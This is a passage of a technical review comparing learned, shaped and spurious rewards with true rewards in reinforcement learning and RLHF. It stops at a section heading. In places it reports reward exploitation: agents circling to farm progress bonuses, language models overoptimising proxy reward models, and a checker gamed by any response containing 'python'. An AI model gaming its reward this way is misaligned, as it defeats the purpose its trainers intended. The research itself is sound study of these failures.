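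The lead was small, and extra exploration may account for some of it. Agents with a learned reward got a bonus for varied behaviour, because a reward that changes during training calls for more exploration. The paper mentions no such bonus for the oracle on the robot tasks.

Another experiment complicates the shaping explanation. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons. That model should also spread credit across a clip, yet on the robot tasks it worked much worse than the one trained on comparisons. They think this is because rewards vary widely in size, which makes exact totals hard to predict. Comparisons may therefore have helped partly because they were easier to predict.

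Labels from people did best on two tasks where people rewarded something the true reward did not emphasise. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, people were told to prefer a robot that stands upright and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The agent trained on their choices clearly outperformed agents trained on the program's labels. The true reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. In the driving game Enduro, players score by passing other cars, which an agent driving at random rarely does. The oracle and the agents trained on the program's labels all struggled. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels beat the oracle.

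Each of these results comes from a single training run with human labels. Enduro's oracle was also weak, since DQN, another algorithm trained on the true reward, reached about the same score as the agent trained on human labels. The oracle scored higher in several other games. Agents trained on the program's labels never matched it in Space Invaders or Breakout, and in Qbert the agent trained on human labels failed to complete the first level.

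### Shaping a reward without changing the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions to a reward are harmless. Their method, potential-based shaping, replaces the reward r with

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The best policy stays the same.

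1. Over two steps, the discounted bonuses add up to [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)]. The two terms with Φ(s₁) cancel, which leaves γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).
2. Over T steps, everything between the first and last states cancels in the same way, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).
3. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀). It depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

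A corridor example shows how much this can help. The agent moves one cell at a time, earns a reward of 1 only for reaching the exit, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If each cell's potential is its optimal value, the highest discounted return available from there, then the potential is 1 for the cell next to the exit, 0.9 for the cell before it, and so on.

| Steps from exit | Potential | True reward, towards exit | True reward, away | Shaped reward, towards exit | Shaped reward, away |
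|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |

Three steps from the exit, the true reward is 0 for a step in either direction, so an agent has to plan ahead or learn from many attempts. With the shaped reward, the agent loses 0.15 as soon as it steps in the wrong direction, so an agent that considers only its next reward will walk straight to the exit.

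This potential is ideal, but calculating it requires solving the task. Designers therefore have to guess, and Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances or subgoals. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as better initial value estimates. This head start matters most when training is short or exploration is difficult. Shaping brings no lasting advantage if the agents with and without it both train until they find the best policy.

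Other bonuses are riskier. Ng and colleagues prove that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal in some task. If a bonus rewards progress but doesn't penalize going back, an agent can earn it repeatedly by going round in circles, as one learning to ride a bicycle did in the 1990s. Bonuses for exploring unfamiliar situations can fail too. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent neglects its task for a part of the environment that keeps changing at random.

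### When preferences reflect regret

A reward model trained on preferences might come close to the ideal shaped reward without anyone designing it that way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, start from how people compare clips. The usual reward model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people are more likely to prefer the one with the lower regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. Without discounting or chance events, the regret of a segment σ is

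$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big[\sum_{\sigma} r+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

where V* is the optimal value of a state. Suppose each step in the corridor now costs 1, so that the optimal value of a cell is minus its distance from the exit. Two agents start four steps from the exit. One takes two steps towards it and the other takes two steps away, so both have a total reward of −2.

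- The agent that moved towards the exit is now two steps away. Its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0.
- The agent that moved away is now six steps from the exit. Its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4.

Most people would prefer the first clip, although the totals are equal. Knox and colleagues also cite their earlier work, in which regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did.

If preferences follow regret, a standard reward model learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is the negative of a single action's regret. In this corridor, it is 0 for a step towards the exit and −2 for a step away. It equals the reward produced by potential-based shaping with Φ = V*, so training on it preserves the best policy and gives the agent immediate feedback on whether each action was right.

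Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 small grid worlds, using 100,000 noiseless preferences that a program generated from regret. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action by trial and error, learned faster with the advantage function estimated from these preferences than with the true reward. In that respect the proxy was a better training signal, though the program had to know the optimal values to generate the preferences.

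The learned function can also mislead the agent, because comparisons between segments of equal length cannot rule out a constant added to every step's reward. If the model adds 2 in the corridor, a step towards the exit earns 2 and a step away earns 0. The agent can then walk back and forth indefinitely, earning 2 per round trip, and it never leaves.

Knox and colleagues predicted such failures from loops, stretches of behaviour that return to the same state. An agent trained on the learned function avoids ending the episode if the function's total over some loop is positive, and tries to end it if the totals for all loops are negative, even if the best policy would carry on. They compared this agent with one that chose the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted the better one in 73 of those.

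One partial remedy is to add zero-reward steps to the training segments after an episode ends, so that the labels help determine the missing constant. A simpler solution is to skip reinforcement learning and choose the action with the highest learned advantage.

### Labels from an expert that has solved the task

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, go further and learn the policy directly from the preferences. They use a form of reinforcement learning that adds a small bonus for varied behaviour. In this setting the optimal policy π* and the optimal advantage A* determine each other:

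$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

The constant α sets the size of the bonus. The probability that someone prefers a segment depends on its total advantage, so Hejna and colleagues replace each advantage with α times the logarithm of the policy's probability for that action. They then train the policy to predict the recorded preferences. If α is 1 and the policy gives the preferred action a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.2, it predicts the preference with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

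PreSa's preference loss is a variant of this method. Direct preference optimization, a common way of training language models on preferences, is the special case in which the segments are single responses to the same prompt.

The main experiments used six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. The recordings came from partly trained agents that succeeded in 16% to 60% of episodes, depending on the task. To label pairs of 64-step segments, Hejna and colleagues trained an expert on these recordings and on new practice in the simulator until it succeeded every time. They then used the expert's value estimates to calculate each segment's regret.

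These labels contain privileged information, which an agent trained on the recorded rewards doesn't have. Suppose a hundred warehouse robots search for an exit and none finds it. If the only reward is for reaching the exit, every recorded reward is zero, so the oracle, an offline agent trained on the true rewards, has nothing to learn from. An expert that knows the building can still prefer the robots that moved in the right direction. An agent trained on the expert's labels could find the exit and beat the oracle, but only because of what the expert learned elsewhere.

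The usual reason for treating the oracle as an upper limit, that anyone with the true rewards could produce the same labels, therefore doesn't hold here. These labels also require optimal values, which may be impossible to work out from the recorded rewards. A fair oracle would need the expert's values or the same extra practice.

In these experiments, the only baseline that used the true reward cloned the highest-scoring share of the recorded episodes. Hejna and colleagues included it to check whether their method could improve on the best recorded behaviour, and the method consistently did. This doesn't show that preferences are a better signal than the reward, because the baseline used the reward only to select episodes and had no access to an expert.

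The comparison with P-IQL, which learns a reward from the same labels and then trains with IQL, is a fairer test of the algorithms because both methods had the expert's help. With one comparison per pair of segments and the robot's state as input, contrastive preference learning beat P-IQL on five of six tasks.

Gong and colleagues generate PreSa's labels from total rewards, so the labels do not have this privilege. But they create a different problem because the loss treats the preferences as evidence of regret. Two segments with equal totals therefore look equally good, even if only one ends close to the goal.

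Contrastive preference learning had mixed results with human labels. On D4RL's Hopper medium-expert data it scored 109.1, compared with 88.6 for P-IQL. However, an agent trained on zero rewards can do almost as well on that dataset. On Walker2d medium-replay it scored only 48.3, compared with 71.6 for P-IQL. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the Walker2d labels did not follow regret, because one person had produced them using rules planned in advance.

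### Offline scores with matched and unmatched oracles

*Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) makes one of the clearest claims to have beaten the true reward. Its method, OPPO (offline preference-guided policy optimization), converts each recorded episode into a short list of numbers that summarises the behaviour. It trains a policy to reproduce an episode from its summary, while searching for an ideal summary that is close to those of preferred episodes and far from those of rejected ones. The final agent is this policy acting on the ideal summary.

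The table below compares OPPO and several other methods with true-reward baselines. Each figure is a sum of normalised scores over the datasets in that row. The data and test procedures differ between papers, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Proxy method | True-reward baseline | Datasets | Same algorithm? | Proxy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO | Decision Transformer | 9 from D4RL | no | 717.7 | 714.5 |
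| OPPO | IQL | 9 from D4RL | no | 717.7 | 692.4 |
| OPPO | CQL | 9 from D4RL | no | 717.7 | 575.2 |
| Decision Transformer, learned reward | Decision Transformer | 9 from D4RL | yes | 683.0 | 714.5 |
| Binary reward labelling | same algorithm, true reward | 9 from D4RL | yes | 586.9 | 764.7 |
| OPPO, human labels | IQL | 4 from D4RL | no | 382.2 | 337.5 |
| IQL, reward from human labels | IQL | 4 from D4RL | yes | 334.9 | 337.5 |
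| OPPO, human labels | IQL | 4 with robot arms | no | 355.3 | 314.3 |
| IQL, reward from human labels | IQL | 4 with robot arms | yes | 298.7 | 314.3 |

The proxy has the higher total in all five rows where the algorithms differ, but the oracle has the higher total in all four rows where they are the same. OPPO's success is therefore probably due more to its algorithm than to the preferences.

OPPO's lead over the Decision Transformer is also too small to count as a win. It totals 3.2 points over nine datasets, and a 9.7-point lead on Hopper medium more than accounts for it. On that dataset, Li and colleagues' zero-reward agent scored higher than OPPO, though it used a different algorithm.

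OPPO also needed many labels to match the Decision Transformer, which used the true reward. The main results used 50,000 preferences generated by a program. On the three Hopper datasets, OPPO's total score fell from 283.1 with 50,000 preferences to 254.2 with 1,000, compared with 275.4 for the Decision Transformer.

OPPO's larger lead with human labels on D4RL depends partly on an unstable IQL baseline. In this comparison, Kang and colleagues report an IQL score of 73.6 on Hopper medium-expert, with a spread of 41.5, but their main table lists 91.5. Using the main table's IQL scores for all four datasets would reduce OPPO's lead from about 45 points to about 12.

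The robot-arm result is stronger. Nearly all of OPPO's lead comes from two datasets recorded by several people with different levels of skill. On one of them, where the arm had to move a can, OPPO scored 86.7 and IQL 56.3. Finding an ideal summary may be a good way to learn from such mixed demonstrations. Researchers could test whether this requires preferences by using the true reward to choose the ideal summary instead.

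*Binary Reward Labeling* allows a close comparison because it trains the same standard offline algorithm on the same steps with either proxy or true rewards. The proxy gives every step in a preferred segment a reward of +1 and every step in a rejected one −1, while the oracle uses the true rewards. The proxy scored higher on only one of nine datasets, HalfCheetah medium-expert, by 92.2 to 87.1. That gap is smaller than the oracle's spread of 11.4, so the result is a tie. On Hopper medium-replay, where Li and colleagues found that the reward matters, the oracle scored 94.1 and the proxy 28.5.

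A matched comparison can still be unfair if one of its shared settings suits only the proxy. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen. Its method, DTR, combines a Decision Transformer with learned action values and uses rewards learned from human preferences. The raw predictions of its several reward models hardly differ between good and bad steps, so DTR rescales and averages them before training. This raised the average score over nine D4RL datasets from 80.3 to 82.9.

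When Tu and colleagues applied the same rescaling to the true rewards, performance fell significantly. Without it, the true-reward agent did about as well as DTR. An experimenter who kept the rescaling in both runs, so that only the signal differed, could have reported that learned rewards beat the true reward when the gap was due to the rescaling hurting the true-reward agent.

### The best reward for a limited agent

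Shaping by potentials is one case of a more general idea. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, propose choosing a reward by the behaviour it produces. The optimal reward problem is to find

$$r^*=\arg\max_{\tilde r\in\mathcal R} J(\pi_{\tilde r})$$

where 𝓡 is the set of rewards under consideration, π_r̃ is the policy that a particular agent ends up with when it trains on r̃, and J is the expected true return. The answer depends on the agent.

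The corridor example shows how much the agent's limits matter. Suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching the exit, and a designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards it, with no penalty for going back. An agent that looks only one step ahead then walks straight to the exit. With the true reward alone, it would wander at random until it was next to the exit.

The same bonus that works very well for the weaker agent prevents an agent that looks three steps ahead from ever leaving. When this agent is next to the exit, leaving at once earns 2, but stepping back, returning and then leaving earns 3, so it steps back. After returning, it faces the same choice and steps back again. With the true reward alone, it would have gone straight to the exit once it was within three steps.

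Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it also penalizes steps back. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) extend shaping theory to agents that are still learning about their environment. They separate the value of gathering information from the value of being in a good position, and give broad criteria for limiting the harm from a badly chosen bonus.

Training a reward model on preferences means finding a function that predicts people's choices. This doesn't solve the optimal reward problem, which is to find a reward function that makes a particular agent perform well. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) address that problem directly in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, with a method that adjusts the reward while the agent is running. A reward model may happen to help with an agent's limits, as human labels did in Enduro, but a better algorithm can remove that benefit.

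## Less accurate reward models that train better language models

A reward model that misranks more responses can still produce a better language model, at least for a while. Early in training, progress depends on how far apart the reward model scores the language model's own responses, which accuracy doesn't measure. In one experiment, training on a learned reward model beat training on the true reward for about one pass through the training prompts. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because a language model that keeps training on an imperfect score eventually gets worse.

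### How a reward model is used and graded

Developers train language models on preferences much as Christiano and colleagues trained robots. They usually start with a language model that has learned to imitate good responses, fit a reward model to people's comparisons, and then train the language model to get high scores from it. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The last step is to find

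$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward model's score and π₀ the language model before this step. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and λ sets the penalty for moving.

A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs of responses in which it scores the better response higher. This share depends on where the responses come from. A reward model may rank a benchmark's responses well but do badly on responses from the language model being trained.

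Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that scores two responses 0.9 and 0.1 is as accurate as one that scores them 0.51 and 0.50, but the two models have very different effects on training.

### Why a perfectly accurate reward can train slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this difference with the reward variance:

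$$\text{Var}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-V)^2\big]$$

V is the average score of the responses that the current language model writes to a prompt.

Suppose a customer asks how to return a parcel. The language model gives one of three responses, and two reward models score them.

| Response | Probability | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
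| Incomplete | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.3 |

A ranks all three pairs correctly. B ranks the wrong response above the incomplete one, so its accuracy is only 67%. Their average scores are 0.496 and 0.34, and their variances are

$$\text{Var}_A=0.2(0.024)^2+0.4(0.004)^2+0.4(-0.016)^2\approx 0.0002$$

$$\text{Var}_B=0.2(0.56)^2+0.4(-0.24)^2+0.4(-0.04)^2\approx 0.086$$

Policy gradient methods, the usual way to train on these scores, make responses more likely if they score above average. In the simplest case, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit changes at the rate

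$$\pi(y)\,(r(y)-V)$$

For the complete response, this is 0.2 × 0.024 = 0.0048 with A and 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.112 with B. Despite B's mistake, the true reward at first rises about seven times as fast with B as with A.

GRPO is an algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Often the scores are all equal, and the language model learns nothing from them. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that this happens when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong.

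Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. They derive a lower limit on the time any reward, including the true one, takes to rise by a fixed amount. This limit is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises it tenfold. The proof starts from a known result that the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update, shrinks with the variance. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training began, so they also show that its rates of change shrink, which keeps training slow.

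They then prove, for the simplest kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is quick. The inaccurate model gives a very high score to a single good response and misranks nearly everything else. The proof shows that this can happen, but few real reward models would be wrong about everything except the best response.

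Multiplying all of A's scores by 25 would solve the problem in the parcel example. The problem is harder to solve with many prompts, because they all share one multiplier. A reward model's scores may vary mostly between prompts, which doesn't help the language model choose between responses to the same prompt.

### Beating the true reward for one pass

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs written by Pythia-2.8B, the small language model they would later train. A sixth reward model was a version of ArmoRM with the same rankings but a lower variance. They then trained Pythia-2.8B three times with each of the six models and three times with ArmoRM itself.

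| Reward | Variance | Accuracy, language model's own responses | Accuracy, dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, variance lowered | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

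All the runs used the same algorithm and prompts, and the oracle trained on the reward that determined its final score. Even so, a proxy did better than the oracle in the "first couple of epochs" out of six. Two epochs in the software used make one pass through the 8,284 prompts, so the lead lasted about one pass. With longer training, the proxies' true reward levelled off sooner than the oracle's and could fall. The early lead was larger in a similar experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model.

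Scaling all the rewards to the same variance may have favoured the proxies. Razin and colleagues divided each reward by its standard deviation over 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts, so that its total variance was 1. ArmoRM's variance of 0.256 therefore means that about a quarter of its variation was between responses to the same prompt, compared with 63% for the first proxy. The common scale left the oracle with a weaker signal, much as the rescaling in Tu and colleagues' experiments suited learned rewards but hurt the true one. Scale is probably not the whole explanation, because multiplying the rewards did not change the trends in preliminary tests, and the optimiser, Adam, largely cancels differences in the overall size of updates.

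Razin and colleagues made the low-variance version of ArmoRM by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, so the language model could learn almost nothing from those prompts. This version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. The result confirms that accuracy isn't enough, but it doesn't show that ordinary reward models often have such low variance.

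Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the language model's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. In four further experiments with the smaller Pythia model, the correlation for variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. With only six reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Variance correlated more strongly with gains in the score used for training, at 0.66 to 0.98.

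### One reward model, different language models

Variance depends on which responses the language model tends to write, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models. Of the four, RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest gain in true reward (0.320) on a version of Llama-3.2-1B that they had fine-tuned themselves, but the smallest gain (0.097) on Meta's instruction-tuned version.

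High variance alone was not enough to train the best language model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every language model and always produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was also the least accurate reward model and never produced the largest gain in true reward.

These results also depend on the training algorithm, RLOO, which compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. GRPO makes a similar comparison but divides the differences by their spread within the group. When Razin and colleagues switched to GRPO, the four reward models produced nearly equal gains of 0.274 to 0.290 on their fine-tuned Llama.

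Later methods try to raise reward variance directly. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the scores before each GRPO update, while *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to them and reports faster training and better results. Noise can keep updates going when all the scores are tied, but it contains no information about which response is better.

### When an error speeds up training

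*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, proves that some errors in a reward make the true reward rise faster by steering the language model away from mediocre responses.

In their example, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and bad ones −1. If the language model gives the best response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30% and a bad one 69%, the average reward is −0.44.

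1. With the true reward, the best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the mediocre one's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37. The mediocre response gains 26 times as fast because the language model already gives it much more often.
2. As the mediocre response takes over, the average approaches 0.8. The best response is then only 0.2 above average and still rare, so progress almost stops.
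3. If a faulty reward gives the mediocre response −1, the average starts at −0.98 and only the best response is above it. The language model moves straight towards the best response.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in the second step can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The policy in the proof is much simpler than a real language model, but an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar effect. Each prompt had two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half marks for meeting either could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could lead it to learn both. In other cases the reverse happened.

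### Moderate accuracy in question answering

Some months before Razin and colleagues' paper, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did. Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, using separate reward models to score relevance, factuality and completeness. They stopped the reward models' training at different points to get accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, a moderately accurate reward model produced the best language model.

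They suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting. Variance may play a part, since the reward model that trained the best language model gave more variable scores than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness. For factuality its scores were less variable, so variance can't explain all three results.

The evidence for a paradox is weak for two other reasons. The judges of the final answers were themselves reward models, with accuracies of only 70% to 78%, so higher scores may not mean better answers. Chen and colleagues also searched many combinations of reward model and training length for the best result. If ten reward models were equally useful, the most accurate one would come first by chance only a tenth of the time.

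Larger studies also find that accuracy poorly predicts the results of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, a standard test of accuracy, tended to produce worse language models after RLHF. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models with 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when they excluded errors that their theory predicts are harmless. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rank correlations between three benchmarks and the results of training with PPO, another common algorithm, ranged from 0.03 to 0.37. Low correlations are partly expected among good reward models because their accuracies differ little.

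Accuracy matters more in best-of-N sampling, where the language model isn't trained. The language model writes N responses, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores counts, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark closely tracked best-of-N results. With PPO, all reasonably good reward models led to similar results, but performance could drop sharply if the reward model and the language model came from different model families.

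### How further training lowers the true score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model keeps training on a proxy. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement, and trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. When they trained a language model on a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

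Best-of-N sampling shows the same effect. In one of their examples, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, a proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy's score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model is evidently imperfect too.

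For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in gold score with

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies had almost the same α but a smaller β, so their peaks came later and were higher.

This result and Razin and colleagues' seem opposed because the two papers measure progress differently. Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against distance, which doesn't show how long the language model took to reach each score. Razin and colleagues plot it against training time. When they also plot it against distance, the more accurate reward models usually do better, because they reach the same true reward with a smaller change to the language model.

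Under the formula, which reward model trains the better language model can depend on how long training lasts. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Suppose two reward models both have α = 1. The fast one has high variance but low accuracy, with β = 0.5, and its d grows by 2 per round of training. The accurate one has β = 0.2, and its d grows by 0.5 per round.

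| Rounds of training | Gain, fast reward model | Gain, accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 1.72 |

A researcher would conclude that the less accurate reward model was better if they stopped after one or two rounds, but worse if they stopped after three. The numbers are invented, but Razin and colleagues' experiment followed the same pattern, with proxies giving better results early and the true reward giving better results later.

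Overoptimisation remains a problem in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the highest achievable gold score followed the square root of log M closely. According to their theory, the gain is limited by both the data and the permitted KL divergence K:

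$$\text{gain}\propto\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

More comparisons therefore allow more optimisation before the gold score falls, but the benefit grows slowly. If data are the limit, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons, M, to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. The experiments used best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of existing responses, so the formula remains untested on language models that go through training.

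Collecting new feedback during training reduces overoptimisation but hasn't eliminated it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), repeatedly retraining the reward model reduced overoptimisation, though the improvement began to level off after three rounds. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that updates restored a proxy's agreement with an expert's judgement, but the language model soon overoptimised the updated proxy too.

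## Random rewards that improve language models at mathematics

Training one language model with rewards decided by coin toss raised its score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training with correct rewards. Much of the gain seems to come from the model more reliably using abilities it already had, since a better prompt can raise the score by a similar amount without any training. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. Their proposed explanations are a side effect of the training algorithm, leaked test questions and the strength of the starting model, but each accounts for only part of the evidence.

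### Sampled answers, an automatic check and clipped updates

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each of the model's answers, so training needs no reward model. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on this kind of training.

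The usual algorithm is GRPO, which turns the reward of each response in a group into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of its rewards. If two of four responses are correct, the rewards might be 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training therefore makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the first and last responses more likely, and those in the other two less likely.

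GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses, so the model changes while it is still learning from text that an earlier version wrote. To limit this drift, GRPO tracks the ratio ρ of each token's new probability to its old one and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With the common setting ε = 0.2, clipping stops GRPO from raising a token's probability further once it is more than 20% above the old value, and from lowering it further once it is more than 20% below.

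### Five rewards for one model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared five rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. They kept the questions, algorithm and settings the same. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, before training, which lasted 300 steps.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain (points) | Final score |
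|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer is right | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | its answer is the one the starting model gave most often | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect | its answer matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | it puts any answer in a box | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Majority voting finished within 2 points of the oracle. The random reward finished 7.7 points below the oracle and took longer to work. After 150 steps, the model had reached 65.0% with random rewards and 78.2% with correct ones. With the format reward it had reached 71.4%, but that score later fell, so the format reward's rank in the table depends on when training stopped.

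The incorrect labels contain some useful information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many are close to the right answer and so reward mostly sound reasoning. They also suggest that a response must state a readable answer to match any label.

Random rewards contain no such information. Most of the responses they reward may well be correct, but GRPO measures every reward against the group's average, so it penalises the unrewarded responses, and most of those may well be correct too. The gains persisted when Shao and colleagues changed the chance of a reward from 50% to 70%, 30% or 0.1%. At 0.1%, only about one of the 1,024 responses in each batch earned a reward. When no responses were rewarded, the model did not change.

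Among other models, OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and the Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and incorrect ones. Results also varied by test. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and 10.2 from random ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions came out after the model's training data was collected, correct rewards helped clearly more than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

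### The habit of writing code

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those written only in words. Random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, which accounts for roughly half of the 21.4-point gain. The estimate is rough because the questions the model first answered in words may be harder or easier than the rest.

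Shao and colleagues also tested the habit directly by making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points without training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and within 20 training steps it used code in over 99% of its answers.

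A reward like this helps only if the habit it reinforces is useful. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic tasks in which a faulty checker accepted any response containing "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a working checker.

But code can't be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect labels still produced their full gain on MATH-500. The researchers suggest that training also reduced other faults, such as repetitive text.

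### Clipping can favour common responses

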